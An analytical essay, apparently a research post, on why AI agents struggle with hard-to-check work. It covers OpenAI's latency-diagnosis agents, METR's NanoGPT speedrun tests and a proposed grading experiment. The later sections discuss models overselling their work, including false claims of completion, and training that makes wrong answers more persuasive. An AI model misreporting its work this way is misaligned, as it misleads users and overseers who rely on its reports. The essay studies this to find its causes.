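Work that is hard to check is usually hard to do for other reasons too. One is that much of the information an experienced professional relies on is never written down. *How OpenAI's Performance Factory keeps ChatGPT fast* describes how OpenAI's engineers found this when they used agents to investigate why ChatGPT had become slower. At first, an engineer had to tell the agent which tools to use and where to look. The team then wrote down its own method, including how to find when a slowdown began and which requests it affected. With those instructions, an agent could go from an alert to a diagnosis in a single run for the types of problem the team had focused on.

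The improvement came from supplying context, without any change to the reward or the architecture. But checkability also helped, because the engineers refined their instructions by testing them on past slowdowns whose causes they already knew. A law firm could write down how its partners choose a settlement offer, but testing whether those instructions led to good offers would be much harder.

Scarce training data could matter too. The web contains many programming problems with correct solutions, but few confidential strategy documents with reliable records of the results. Scarcity could also explain the 25% success rate for code that runs models, since companies keep much of that code private. If so, models would do this work badly because they have seen too little of it, even when it is easy to test.

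Vague instructions make work hard to do and hard to grade. A request for "a strong memo", for example, gives neither the model nor the grader a clear standard. The short task lengths Naam calculated for OpenAI's agents already account for ambiguous requests, so vagueness seems to explain only part of the difference between benchmarks and real work.

Finally, open-ended projects tend to be long, and OpenAI's agents succeed less often on longer tasks. Over the six months before September, more than half of their successes on tasks of four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*. An intervention can supply missing context, clarify the request or catch a mistake, so this figure doesn't show why the agents needed help.

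### Easy to score, but still difficult

A task can also be difficult when anyone can check the result. METR tested agents on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. The score is the training time. Volunteers had already cut it from about 45 minutes to under two, and METR asked agents to improve on a record from March 2026. Each run cost up to $10,000.

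The apparent gains from GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 turned out to be random noise. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become more expensive* reports that GPT-5.5 improved the time by about 1% and Opus 4.8 by about 1.5%. METR estimates, with great uncertainty, that people spend about $2,500 for each 1% improvement, so $10,000 would buy about 4%. A clear score alone was not enough for these models, though newer ones may do better. The contest's human participants had spent most of their time on ideas that didn't work, and research of that kind is hard even when its results are easy to measure.

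Kinniment and colleagues found, in a November 2026 report for METR, that models are also improving on tasks that are hard to score. METR's chart of time horizons can't show this progress because the original tasks were all automatically scorable. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, quotes METR's admission that automatic scoring tends to make tasks less open-ended and to reduce the need for value judgments.

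That finding counts against the idea that models improve only where a program can mark their answers. Skills learned on checkable problems may carry over to other work, or developers may have found better ways to grade it. Both possibilities are compatible with a version of the incentive explanation in which poor grading slows improvement and encourages overselling but doesn't prevent improvement.

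### How to separate checkability from difficulty

Comparing proofs with strategy memos can't show why models do worse on the memos, because the two differ in nearly every way. Researchers could learn more by comparing tasks that take lawyers equally long, use the same files and come with equally detailed instructions. For example, one task could be to calculate the rent owed under a complicated lease, which a program can check, and the other to advise on whether to settle the dispute, which a program can't check. Even then, the advice might require knowledge or skill that the calculation doesn't.

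A cleaner test would keep the assignments the same and change only how carefully graders check the work during training. Researchers could train two copies of one model to write the same legal memos. Graders would have ten minutes for each memo from the first copy. For each memo from the second, they would have two days and access to every source. A separate panel of lawyers would then judge new memos from both copies without knowing which copy wrote each one, and would count both legal errors and false claims of completion.

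If a copy of the model trained with careful grading wrote better memos and more honest reports than one trained with hurried grading, poor checking would be a cause of both the bad advice and the overselling. If it became more honest but gave no better advice, the reward would explain the overselling, and the bad advice would more likely come from missing knowledge or ability. If careful grading changed neither, the incentive explanation would be much weaker. Wen and colleagues have shown that training with hurried human evaluators can make wrong answers more persuasive without making answers more accurate. The main expense of the experiment would be paying evaluators to take their time.
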